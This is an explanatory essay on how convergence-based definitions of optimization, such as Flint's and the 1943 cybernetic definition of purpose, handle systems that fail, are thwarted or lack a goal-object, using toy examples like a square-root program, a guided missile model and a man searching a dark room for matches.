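# How definitions of optimization based on reaching a target handle systems that fail, are thwarted or are misinformed

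## What convergence-based definitions require

In computer science, optimization means searching for the input that makes a function as large or as small as possible. Engineers use the word more loosely, for improving a factory or a product until it serves its purpose well. AI safety researchers want a definition that covers both uses and also applies to living things, because much of their worry about powerful AI concerns systems that push the world towards particular outcomes even when something gets in the way. One option is a convergence-based definition, under which a system optimizes only if it tends to evolve from a larger set of starting states into a small set of states, regardless of any beliefs, plans or intentions.

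Defining optimization as convergence on a target has a precursor in a cybernetic definition of purpose from 1943. It is unclear whether such a definition can count as an optimizer a system that seems to pursue a target but doesn't reach it. For example, a guided missile can miss, a man can search the wrong house for his keys, and a chess program can be too weak to win a single game. The answer depends largely on what "tends" to reach a target means.

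Optimization has no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are). Dovetail adds that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a configuration in a target set from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must keep evolving towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are disturbances to its state while it is running, such as somebody moving a part.

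Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. The program keeps an estimate x and measures the estimate's error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x squared is exactly two. On each pass through its loop, the program calculates the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. If the estimate is 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is within a hundred-millionth of zero, which takes about 1,300 passes.

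Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference, but this one computes the slope at 3, descends from there and still ends at the square root of two. It is robust to changes in only one variable, not in the code or the hardware, though Flint does not require robustness to every kind of change.

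He includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, which is too broad for the code he prints. A starting estimate of −1 converges to minus the square root of two. An estimate of exactly 0 stays at 0 because the slope is zero. An estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900 on the next pass, then grows in magnitude until the program crashes. The unbroken range of starting estimates that lead to the right answer runs from just above 0 to a little under 16. The mistake doesn't undermine the idea, but it shows how easy it is to get a basin wrong by relying on a system's purpose without checking what the system does.

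Another of his examples is a ball in a valley. The ball can start anywhere on the slopes, and it rolls until it rests at the bottom. It still ends there after a nudge or a change in speed. A cube in its place would not reach the bottom, and a barrier across the slope would also stop the ball.

Flint then adds a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom and is intelligent enough to move it over the barrier. The target set and the range of starting positions for the ball stay the same, but the system now recovers from disturbances that would have stopped the ball alone. He concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the ball alone optimizing weakly and the ball with the robot more strongly.

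The robot also adds new weak points. One flipped bit in its memory could leave it inert. A reversed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. The system would then still converge robustly, but on a different target set. An observer who knew only what the builders intended would record a failure every time, even though the system had converged.

### The system as a whole

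In both examples Flint judges a physically closed system that contains the engine of optimization and its object. He considers the ball, the valley and the robot together and looks for a tendency in the whole. In his building site example, he imagines the builders, their materials, the blueprint, food, beds and a power source inside a sealed chamber, and says that this system tends to evolve into one with a house in it. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back.

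Flint declines to single out the engine because some optimizing systems don't have one. A growing tree converges on a full-grown tree from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, and no one part makes the rest grow. Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since somebody without a liver earns nothing. Flint replied that the person and the economy together make up an optimizing system, and that the question about the liver need not have an answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

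This choice causes a problem for systems that fail. A robot arm with a vase in front of it and the same arm locked in a cupboard belong to two different closed systems. The first may converge on the vase being in its place while the second converges on nothing of interest. But most people who ask whether the robot is trying to move the vase expect a single answer about the robot that holds in both cases.

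### Attractors and some non-examples

Flint says his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with an attractor. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time as a function of that state, and an attractor is a set of states towards which the system evolves from a range of starting states, called its basin. A reviewer of the post called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting state there. That is right if there is no deadline, but with a deadline, a late disturbance can leave the system inside its basin without enough time to reach the target.

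Convergence-based definitions are close to the definition of an attractor, so they count some very dull things as optimizing. Dovetail accepts this in *Defining optimization*, where it treats simple attractors as boring optimizers and is interested only in the ones people call agents.

Other systems do not qualify. Flint finds no target set for moving billiard balls, because displacing one of them changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Nor does a capped bottle of water, which Filan had raised as a problem for other definitions, because the water only remains where it already was. The target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule put outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

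Whether the billiard table optimizes depends, though, on how friction is treated. One commenter relayed a colleague's argument that without friction, and with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until each dropped into a pocket. If friction is part of the system, the table does not optimize. If friction is an outside perturbation, the table tends towards having every ball in a pocket but never gets there. The colleague took the second description seriously, noting that the definition requires a system to tend towards a target, not to reach it. The definition has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions, so someone could likewise attribute another system's failure to reach its target to bad luck.

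The opposite abuse is to claim, after any run of any system, that the system was optimizing for exactly what happened. By that reasoning, a missile that comes down in a field is a very effective optimizer for hitting that spot. Dovetail lists this among the difficult cases in *Defining optimization*. It does not consider it a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it. The obvious safeguard is to name the target set before the run and not change it afterwards.

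### A formal statement

Suppose that time runs in steps. Let S be the set of all states that the system can be in, and let f be the rule that gives the next state from the present one. Write F(x, t) for the state that the system is in t steps after starting at x. To say that the system optimizes, one has to name a basin B inside S, a target set G that lies inside B and is much smaller than it, and a number of steps T. The claim is then that

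F(x, T) is in G for every x in B,

and that the system still ends in G when a perturbation of some permitted kind shifts its state along the way.

The time limit T addresses a thermodynamic problem. If any of Flint's systems were sealed in a chamber for long enough, its power would run out and its materials would decay into a uniform gas, so no system stays in its target set for ever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring the tendency only up to some time T. *Defining optimization* makes a similar point about ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space, and Dovetail infers that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. T also makes it possible to say that a system has failed, because without a deadline the system might still reach its target later.

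Saying that the target set is "much smaller" than the basin requires a way to measure the size of a set of states, and the result depends on the choice of S more than one would like. As a commenter observed, anyone can add dummy variables to the description of a system and have the rule reset them all to zero at every step. This makes the basin arbitrarily large while the target set stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like a powerful optimizer. A claim that something optimizes is therefore always relative to a description of it, and a fair description should leave out such variables.

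### Three readings of "tendency"

The formula is stricter than the verbal definition. Another commenter complained that the post never defined what it means to evolve towards the target set. The commenter said that either the system must actually reach a target state, or the definition needs a measure of distance to determine whether the system is getting closer. Once a measure ranks all the states, a sharp line between targets and other states may add nothing. Proposals based on a utility function (a score for every state) start from this idea.

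The strictest reading requires every starting point in the basin to lead to the target set by time T. The formula expresses this, and Flint's wording suggests it too, since he describes the system as moving "predictably" towards its targets "from any point" in the basin. A weaker reading requires only that most starting points, say four in five, lead there. This reading needs a way to weight the starting points, because "most" has no meaning until we know how likely each one is.

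A tendency may instead mean that the distance to the target set shrinks at every step, whether or not it ever reaches zero. A system can pass this test forever without reaching the target, and some systems that do reach it fail the test. The robot that has to lift the ball over a barrier moves it away from the bottom of the valley before bringing it nearer, so it fails if distance is measured by height, even though the ball ends up at the bottom. A measure that allows for barriers would avoid this problem, but choosing one requires knowing the way to the target.

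### A missile that hits

A deliberately crude missile brings the readings apart. Let x be its sideways error in metres, that is, how far to the right of the target it is heading, with negative numbers for the left. At each step the guidance removes a fraction g of the error:

x_next = (1 − g)x

Suppose the correction strength g is 0.5, the missile can start anywhere within 200 m on either side, and a hit is an error of at most 1 m after ten steps. Then the basin B runs from −200 to 200, the target set G runs from −1 to 1, and T is 10, so B is 200 times as wide as G.

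Each step halves the error. A missile that starts 200 m off is less than a metre off after eight steps and finishes about 0.2 m from the centre after ten. A missile that starts closer also finishes closer, so every start in the basin produces a hit.

The missile can also recover from a disturbance. Suppose a gust after the third step pushes the error from 25 m to 60 m. The seven remaining steps divide that error by 128, so the missile ends a little under half a metre off target. The largest error it can correct in time falls as the deadline approaches, from 128 m after three steps to 2 m after nine.

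The number x describes the missile and its target together, much as Flint would want. The equation holds only while the sensor reads correctly, the fins respond and the air affects the missile as expected.

With weaker corrections, the three readings no longer agree. The table assumes that starts are spread evenly over the 400 m.

| Correction strength g | Final error from a 200 m start | Share of starts that hit | Readings satisfied |
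|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m | 100% | every start; most starts; getting closer |
| 0.4 | 1.2 m | 83% | most starts; getting closer |
| 0.3 | 5.6 m | 18% | getting closer |

The mechanism is the same in every row and differs only in strength. Anyone who thinks the missile with g = 0.3 is still homing on its target, just badly, is in effect using the "getting closer" reading. The strict reading implies that homing stops when g falls below about 0.41, and that this threshold would be different if the missile had twelve steps.

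### Three kinds of failure

A thwarted system would normally reach its target, but an obstacle or disturbance stops it, as when a strong gust catches the missile just before the last step. A misinformed system acts suitably given what it registers or believes, but that information is false, as when the missile's sensor follows a decoy. An incompetent system pursues a target but lacks the ability to reach it in the situations it meets, like the missile with g = 0.3 that always has to start from 200 m.

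Failure, thwarting and misinformation can all produce the same miss, so a single miss does not reveal which of them occurred. Nor does it settle whether the definition applies, because the definition covers a whole set of starts and disturbances, and a run is only one path through them. If a tendency requires only that most starts succeed, occasional misses are expected, about one time in six at g = 0.4. If it requires only that the system get closer to the target, a miss is no evidence unless somebody tracked the error along the way.

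A single run can refute only the strict reading, and only if the run began inside the basin and nothing disturbed it. Even then, a defender can claim a smaller basin. For example, the missile with g = 0.4 misses from 200 m, but it never misses from within 165 m if nothing disturbs it.

A single hit proves just as little. A missile with g = 0 has no guidance, so if it starts half a metre off line, it finishes half a metre off line, which counts as a hit. Distinguishing it from the guided missile requires starting both further off line or giving them a push.

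## The missing goal-object and other objections to cybernetic purpose

Flint's definition closely resembles one that is more than seventy years older. In 1943 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, defined purpose by the condition that behaviour leads towards. Philosophers then argued for two decades about what such a definition implies when the behaviour fails. Most of their objections apply to target sets with little change, but the objection that the thing sought may not exist applies only in an altered form.

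### The 1943 definition

The definition came out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine that would use an aircraft's track to work out where to aim. Malapi-Nelson (2015) recounts in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* that a shell could take 20 seconds to reach the aircraft's height, and by then the aircraft might be two miles further on. The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. But it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one.

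With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this idea into a general classification in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper looks at an object only from the outside, through its effects on its surroundings and their effects on it, and counts any change of the object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. The behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as when somebody throws a stone.

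"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with something else, in space or in time. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, even though people design clocks for a purpose, because its movement is not directed towards any particular final condition.

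Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, but they defend the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the individual muscles follow automatically. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore regard the purpose in such an action as a physiological fact that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

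Rosenblueth and colleagues also hold that an object needs signals from the goal at some time in order to attain it. In negative feedback, these signals indicate how far the object is from the goal and restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. Sometimes the signals come only before the movement, as when a frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the strike. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback corrects while it is going on.

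The 1943 definition distinguishes a behaving object from its surroundings, while Flint's definition covers a whole closed system. The 1943 definition also treats the goal as a relation between that object and some other thing, rather than as a set of states, as Flint does.

### Purposeful behaviour that fails

The 1943 definition does not require the object to reach the final condition, and Rosenblueth and colleagues describe two cases in which it doesn't. One is a machine designed to run into a moving light, which steers by the light's direction and intensity. If the machine swings too far when following a movement of the light, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back and swings too far the other way. The swings grow until the machine misses the light.

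The other case is a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. At rest he seems to have no trouble moving. When a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. They write that "the purpose will not be fulfilled", so they clearly think he has one.

The crude missile described earlier behaves like the machine if its corrections are too strong. Each step multiplies its sideways error by 1 − g. At g = 1.5 the error halves and changes sides at every step, so the missile weaves but still hits from anywhere in its basin. At g = 2.2 each correction is more than twice the size it should be. An error of 10 m to the right becomes 12 m to the left, then 14.4 m to the right, and about 62 m after ten steps. Fewer than one start in a thousand now ends in a hit, and those starts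 are all within about 16 cm of the right line. Since the error grows at every step, this missile fails even the "getting closer" reading of a tendency, so it is not optimizing for a hit on Flint's definition.

The 1943 paper's definition is harder to apply to a machine that overshoots. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they explain the overshooting by saying that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. Taken literally, this means that the machine stops being purposeful once its swings start to grow. They could reply that the feedback stays negative for slow movements, so the machine would still catch a slowly drifting light, but this reply depends on what the machine would do in other conditions.

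The patient's case raises a different problem for the "getting closer" reading. As his glass gets closer to his mouth, his chances of drinking from it get worse, so whether he is getting closer to his goal depends on whether we measure the glass's distance from his mouth or his chances of drinking the water.

Rosenblueth and colleagues identify the goals of the failing machine and the patient by telling the reader that somebody designed the machine to hit the light and that somebody asked the patient to carry the glass. Neither fact is part of the behaviour that an observer sees. Their treatment of the clock also implies that a designer's purpose does not make a machine's own performance purposeful. An observer can infer a torpedo's goal from the result when it hits a ship, but not when it misses. To identify the goal in cases of failure, Rosenblueth and colleagues rely on the kind of evidence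 that their method was meant to do without.

### Taylor's criticism and the exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he remarks that a perfectly still object "behaves", by the 1943 definition, if other things move around it. He adds that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", which can mean a constant relationship between kinds of things, such as the hands of a clock. Taylor took them to mean only that two things are related to each other in some way, and he thought the stricter meaning would not change their argument.

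With the unstated step filled in, the objection runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a correlation with something else.
2. Any mutual relationship between two things is a correlation.
3. Whenever a process ends, the object stands in some relationship of space and time to other things.
4. So an observer may interpret any process that ends as directed to the condition in which it ended.

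This is the same problem as with the missile that lands in a field and so counts as an excellent optimizer for hitting that spot. A supporter of the 1943 definition can answer that the correlation has to be "definite", but someone must then specify that correlation before the process ends.

In Malapi-Nelson's account, Taylor also imagined a ship pulling a torpedo by a rope tied to its nose. If something knocks the torpedo off course, the rope brings it back, and it eventually reaches the ship. Taylor argued that this torpedo is teleological too by the cyberneticists' standard.

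The 1943 classification contains an answer, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive. But if the torpedo had a motor and the rope only steered it, it would move under its own power, and it's hard to see why being steered by tugs on a rope should count for less than being steered by sounds picked up by a microphone. The cyberneticists would do best to accept that the motorized torpedo is purposeful. Flint could accept even the original one as a weak optimizer, like the ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley.

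Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, even the statement that a system may reach a final condition. According to Malapi-Nelson, they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. They also accused him of relying on a Newtonian picture of cause and effect that does not suit complex systems, which Malapi-Nelson considers probably their strongest argument. This argument does little to support their definition, however, because the definition's wording about final conditions and correlations applies to both simple and complex systems.

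Another of Rosenblueth and Wiener's points is more relevant to failure. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) cites their remark that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent victims, against its designer's intentions. On this view, a machine's goal depends on how it works and not on what anyone wanted from it. That seems right for a weapon that does kill people. But then Rosenblueth and Wiener can no longer appeal to the designer to say what the overshooting machine was trying to hit. They would have to find the goal in the machine's behaviour, which consists of wider and wider swings.

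They had also rebuked Taylor for never stating his own view of purpose. In a rejoinder he granted that this was fair, denied that it weakened his criticisms, and offered an account based on belief and desire. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor still held that it is difficult to pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He added that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

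Explaining goals in terms of belief and desire easily accounts for failure. A man can want matches and believe there are some in the drawer even if there are none, and he is still looking for matches if he never finds any. But on this account, a torpedo has a goal only if it has beliefs and desires in some sense, or if it gets its goal from people who do.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) revives a related complaint from mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers, who argued that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it, and that cybernetics never supplied one. The complaint applies more strongly to Flint's definition than to the 1943 one, because Flint declines even to say which part of the system is doing the optimizing.

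### Scheffler and the cat at the mousehole

Rosenblueth and colleagues left the phrase "directed to" largely unexplained. Later writers in the same tradition, including the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in 1953, tried to explain it through observable patterns of success. Tugby summarizes these patterns as plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for some range of disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. These are essentially Flint's basin of attraction and robustness to perturbations, so objections to Braithwaite usually apply to Flint as well.

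The American philosopher Israel Scheffler made several such objections in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and in his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). According to Tugby, Scheffler argued that accounts like Braithwaite's let an observer ascribe a goal to a system only on the basis of similar behaviour in the past. The observer must have watched systems of that type reach the outcome by various routes and despite various disturbances. Yet much behaviour aims at goals that it seldom or never reaches. The philosopher Nissen later called these accounts "trial and success" theories for that reason. They offer no way to tell a system that always fails to reach its goal from one that has no goal.

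One possible answer is to judge an individual by what is typical of its kind. The book *Teleology* describes how the philosopher Christopher Boorse does this for biological functions. Neither a severely diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective, because hearts typically pump blood and spoons don't. His critics ask what happens if a pandemic stops most hearts, so that pumping is no longer typical. Boorse replies that the comparison should cover a longer stretch of the kind's history.

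This answer would help with a faulty missile from a reliable production line, but not with a one-of-a-kind machine that has never worked. People still talk confidently about what such machines were for, even though their history contains no successes, however far back we look.

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could begin to answer the objection by dropping the requirement that the causal chain end in the goal. But he argued that nothing would then determine which goal the behaviour had. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a bird just as well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

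Later philosophers answered with counterfactuals, such as that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler had already pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one within its reach, but this does not mean the cat was crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

### Three separate difficulties

Scheffler's 1959 essay is also closely associated with the problem of the missing goal-object, in which behaviour is directed at something that does not exist. A typical example is a man groping around a dark room for matches when the room contains none.

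People easily confuse the problem of the missing goal-object with goal-failure, in which the goal is never attained. The overshooting machine fails even though the light it misses exists. The goal-object can also be missing when behaviour succeeds, as when the builders in Flint's sealed chamber start work with no house and finish with one.

| | Goal attained | Goal not attained |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-object exists from the start | a torpedo hits a ship | the machine overshoots the light |
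| Goal-object does not exist at the start | builders finish a house | a man gropes for matches in a room without any |

The difficulty of multiple goals differs from the others because it concerns what an observer can work out, and it can arise in any of the four cells. A cat that catches a mouse may have been after that particular mouse, any mouse, or anything edible that came out of the hole. Success narrows the choice because the goal is likely to be related to the result. After a failure, the observer doesn't have that clue.

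### From goal-objects to target sets

The argument from the missing goal-object starts from the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a correlation with another object. A correlation relates two things, so both have to exist. But the man in the dark room is behaving purposefully even though there is no match for his hand to be correlated with. The definition therefore leaves out a clear case of purpose.

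Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition requires behaviour directed to a condition in which the correlation holds, but the correlation need not hold yet, so a machine that misses can still have a purpose. They could argue in reply that if the condition never has to come about, it shouldn't matter that the match does not exist.

Whether the goal-object exists matters, because something has to make the final condition one that involves a match rather than a candle. One can point to the object if it exists, but otherwise only a description is left. Someone who wants to keep the definition therefore has to replace the object with a description of the final condition.

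A target set is already such a description. "The man has a match in his hand" picks out a set of states of the room without naming any particular match, and the set is well defined even if the room is never in any of those states. A convergence-based definition relates the system's behaviour to this set of possible states, so the objection that a relation needs two existing things no longer counts against it. Flint's building site is not a problem either, since the states with a finished house can serve as the target set before construction begins.

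This works only if the state space S includes states that the system will never be in. Suppose that S includes only arrangements of what is actually in the dark room, and that the room has no matches or candles. Then the set of states in which the man has a match in his hand is empty, and so is the set in which he has a candle. Sets with the same members are identical, so looking for matches would have the same target as looking for candles. To distinguish the two, S must also include states with matches and states with candles.

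Flint's square-root program can be altered so that its intended target set is empty, however the states are described. If the 2 in its error formula is changed to −2, the program searches for a square root of −2, which no real number can be. The error is now (x² + 2)², and its slope, 4x(x² + 2), is zero only when x is 0. From any moderate starting estimate, the program moves steadily to 0 and stops there, just as it would after finding a root, although the error is still 4. The system converges robustly, but its target set contains 0, which is not a square root of −2. The same difficulty arises for a planner whose goal is impossible.

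### A closed room with no matches

The difficulty is more interesting when the missing object is one that could exist, such as a box of matches. Suppose the dark room has twelve places where a matchbox could be. The man starts at one of them and checks one place a minute, going round the room in order. If he finds the box, he keeps hold of it. The target set consists of the states in which he is holding the box, and the deadline is twelve minutes.

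He can start in any of twelve places and the box can be in any of twelve, which makes 144 starting states. From every one of them, he gets the box within twelve minutes. If somebody moves the box to a place he has already checked, he finds it on his next round, though the deadline would have to allow for the extra time. Over these states, the system satisfies even the strict reading of Flint's definition.

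If we take the box away and lock the door, the man can still start in any of twelve places, but the room contains nothing to make a match from, so he will never have one in his hand, however long he has. The target set can still be defined, but the system cannot reach it from any state that it can actually be in. The problem of the missing goal-object therefore returns, because there is no basin of attraction among those states and it makes no sense to say that the system tends towards the target.

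The verdict depends on which starting states the definition takes into account:

| Starting states | Number | Ending with the box in hand |
|---|---|---|
| The box is somewhere in the room | 144 | all |
| The box may or may not be in the room | 156 | 144, or about 92% |
| The box is not in the room | 12 | none |

The figure of 92% comes from giving the absence of the box the same weight as each of the twelve places where it could be. If rooms like this one lack matches half the time, the figure falls to 50%, even though the man searches in the same way. Whether "most" starts succeed therefore depends partly on how common matches are.

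The "getting closer" reading doesn't settle the matter. The number of unchecked places falls from twelve to zero during the first round, which looks like progress, but it falls the same way when there is nothing to find. The real distance to the target, measured for example in minutes until he has the box, would be infinite throughout.

A defender of the definition has at least three answers. The simplest is to accept the result. Flint's definition applies to closed systems, and the man and this room together do not tend towards a state in which he holds a match. Flint was content to leave the question about the liver unanswered, and he could do the same with the question of what the man alone is doing.

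This is consistent, but it loses a distinction people care about. Another man in the same room might sit on the floor for twelve minutes and do nothing. He would also end without a match from all twelve starting places, so with matches as the target, the definition classifies both men the same way, even though only one of them is looking for matches.

The defender might instead choose a target set that includes both possible outcomes of the search, since after twelve minutes the searching man either has the box or has checked every place. He reaches this target from all 156 starting states, and the man on the floor does not. This restores the distinction, but only by counting the failed search as a success. The man would not agree that he had got what he wanted, and he would still take a box of matches if someone offered him one. The same method would let us describe the missile that always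 misses as optimizing for "either a hit or an empty fuel tank".

The remaining answer is to count states in which the room contains matches, even though the locked room cannot reach any of them. The man is then looking for matches because he would find them in a room that had some. This seems closest to what people ordinarily mean, and it distinguishes him from the man on the floor. But it changes the system under discussion, because a room with a matchbox has different contents and is neither a later state of this room nor a slightly disturbed one. The defender now needs a rule for which additions to allow.

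Scheffler's bowl of cream poses a difficulty for that rule. Suppose one man wants matches and another wants a candle, and both search a room in the same order. In a room with neither, they move identically from every starting place, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. They differ only in rooms that contain matches or a candle. To say what either man is looking for, the defender must therefore count states with matches and states with candles. But if the man who wants matches would also pick up a banknote he happened to find, counting states with banknotes will give him a second target that had nothing to do with his search.

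## A missile that misses: tendencies that are blocked

The man in the dark room would have found matches if the room had contained any. Similarly, people defend a missile that misses by saying it would have hit if nothing had gone wrong. How well that defence works depends on what went wrong.

### Three failed runs

The crude missile with a correction strength of 0.5 halves its sideways error at each of ten steps. If it starts 200 m to the right of its target and nothing disturbs it, it finishes about 0.2 m off, within the 1 m that counts as a hit.

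Suppose a steady gust pushes the missile 2 m further to the right at every step. The error still falls quickly at first, because half of a large error is much more than 2 m. But at 4 m, each correction removes the same 2 m that the gust then adds, so the error settles towards 4 m and the missile misses by about 4.2 m.

On another flight there is no gust, but the guidance loses power after six steps. The error stays at about 3.1 m, although two more corrections would have produced a hit. On a third flight the air is still and the power holds, but somebody has set the correction strength to 2.2. The missile overcorrects by more at every step and misses by about 1,240 m.

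| Error after | Undisturbed | Steady gust | Power lost | Strength 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 50 m | 53 m | 50 m | 288 m |
| 4 steps | 12.5 m | 16.3 m | 12.5 m | 415 m |
| 6 steps | 3.1 m | 7.1 m | 3.1 m | 597 m |
| 8 steps | 0.8 m | 4.8 m | 3.1 m | 860 m |
| 10 steps | 0.2 m | 4.2 m | 3.1 m | 1,240 m |

Most people would say that the missile in the gust had a tendency to hit and that the gust blocked that tendency. The missile itself was the same as in the undisturbed run. The missile without power had the tendency for six steps and then lost it. The overcorrecting missile never had it, since it missed by more than a kilometre with nothing in its way.

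Counting hits gives a very different ranking. Suppose each problem recurs on every flight and starts are spread evenly over the 400 m. The missile whose power fails after six steps hits from any start within 64 m, which is 32% of them. The overcorrecting missile hits from fewer than one start in a thousand. The missile in the gust is the only one with nothing wrong with it, but it ranks last because it never hits, ending between 3.8 m and 4.2 m to the right wherever it starts.

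Relaxing the requirement that a system reach its target a little doesn't help. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), notes that theories in the cybernetic tradition require only that a system oscillate around its goal or approach it ever more closely, because such systems do not always succeed. He objects that these theories would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system, namely the state it keeps returning to. The same objection applies to the missile in the gust, which isn't malfunctioning but approaches a line 4 m to the right of its target and returns to that line after a push.

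### The reply that a tendency concerns what would happen

The main reply is that a system can have a tendency even if it never produces the result, just as salt has a tendency to dissolve in water even if nobody ever puts it in any. Flint's definition can be read as requiring that the system actually enter the target set (an arrival reading) or only that it would do so under suitable conditions (a dispositional reading).

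The dispositional reading agrees with what most people would say about the three runs. The missile would have finished 0.2 m from the target without the gust in one run, or with power for all ten steps in another. The overcorrecting missile missed without a gust or power failure, so it had no tendency to hit.

Flint needs something like this reading anyway, because no system starts from every point in its basin or undergoes every disturbance it could survive. When *The ground of optimization* refers to "any" starting point, its claim is therefore mostly about runs that never happen. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter pointed out that the framework has no place for what an AI is trying to do. Flint went further in his reply and suggested considering an AI that would achieve the goal in a large set of benign environments, though perhaps not in unlikely conditions. He conceded that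 this missed the spirit of the idea, which he thought was about looking inside the AI.

### Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel

Philosophers and biologists had been defining goals through hypothetical cases since 1950, though their definitions had less room for failure than one might expect. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff introduced "directive correlation". Take a system's response R, the state E of its surroundings at the same moment, and a later outcome G. The response is directively correlated to the surroundings with respect to G if there is some earlier condition C, with a range of possible values, such that:

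1. any change of C within that range would have changed both R and E;
2. each matching pair of R and E, including the pair that actually occurred, leads to G;
3. no other combination of those values of R and E leads to G.

For example, let C be the position of a ship's wheel, E the place the ship is heading for, and R the heading of a missile tracking the ship. If the helmsman turns the ship left, the missile turns left, and if he had turned it right, the missile would have turned right. The missile hits if both turn the same way and misses if they turn in opposite directions. The third condition excludes a missile with a blast so large that its heading makes no difference.

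Tugby cites Sommerhoff as an early example of a counterfactual account, which appeals to what would have happened if things had been different. But Sommerhoff's hypothetical cases vary only C, and condition 2 covers what actually happened. In a steady gust, the missile can match every turn of the ship and still pass 4 m to the right, so its headings are not directively correlated to the ship's movements with respect to a hit. They could be directively correlated with respect to passing 4 m to the right, but that is again the wrong goal.

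Braithwaite varied the surroundings more freely. According to Tugby's book *Teleology*, he considered all the sets of conditions in which a system attains a given goal and called their range its "variancy". He counted behaviour as plastic if the system could attain the goal in more than one such set. The crude missile's variancy covers every start within 200 m and any steady gust of up to about 0.4 m per step, but not a gust of 2 m. The missile is therefore plastic in general under Braithwaite's account, but the account doesn't cover the run in the strong gust.

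The requirement for plasticity is also very easy to meet. An unguided missile hits its target from any starting point within 1 m of the right line, so if different starting points count as different conditions, even that missile is slightly plastic.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a more detailed account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He considered a system with several parts and a goal state G that depends on the states of those parts. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in ways that keep the system in G or move it back toward G. Nagel also counted changes in the surroundings as variations, and held that a wider range makes a system more directively organized.

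His standard example is the concentration of water in a mammal's blood, which Bedau puts at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change and the concentration returns to about 90%.

Nagel also required the parts to be independent, meaning that the state of one does not determine the state of another at the same moment. A Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed with a pair of spinning arms, meets this condition. If an engineer unhooks it from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. Nagel meant the condition to exclude a marble in a bowl, where the laws of motion link the displacement to the restoring force.

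Bedau tries and rejects five versions of the condition. For instance, a steel pendulum above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. Nagel's later version required the system itself to balance the forces through the way its parts are arranged. Bedau replies that breaking a bowl destroys the marble's tendency just as unhooking the governor destroys the engine's. Flint needs none of these conditions because he accepts the ball in a valley as a weak optimizer.

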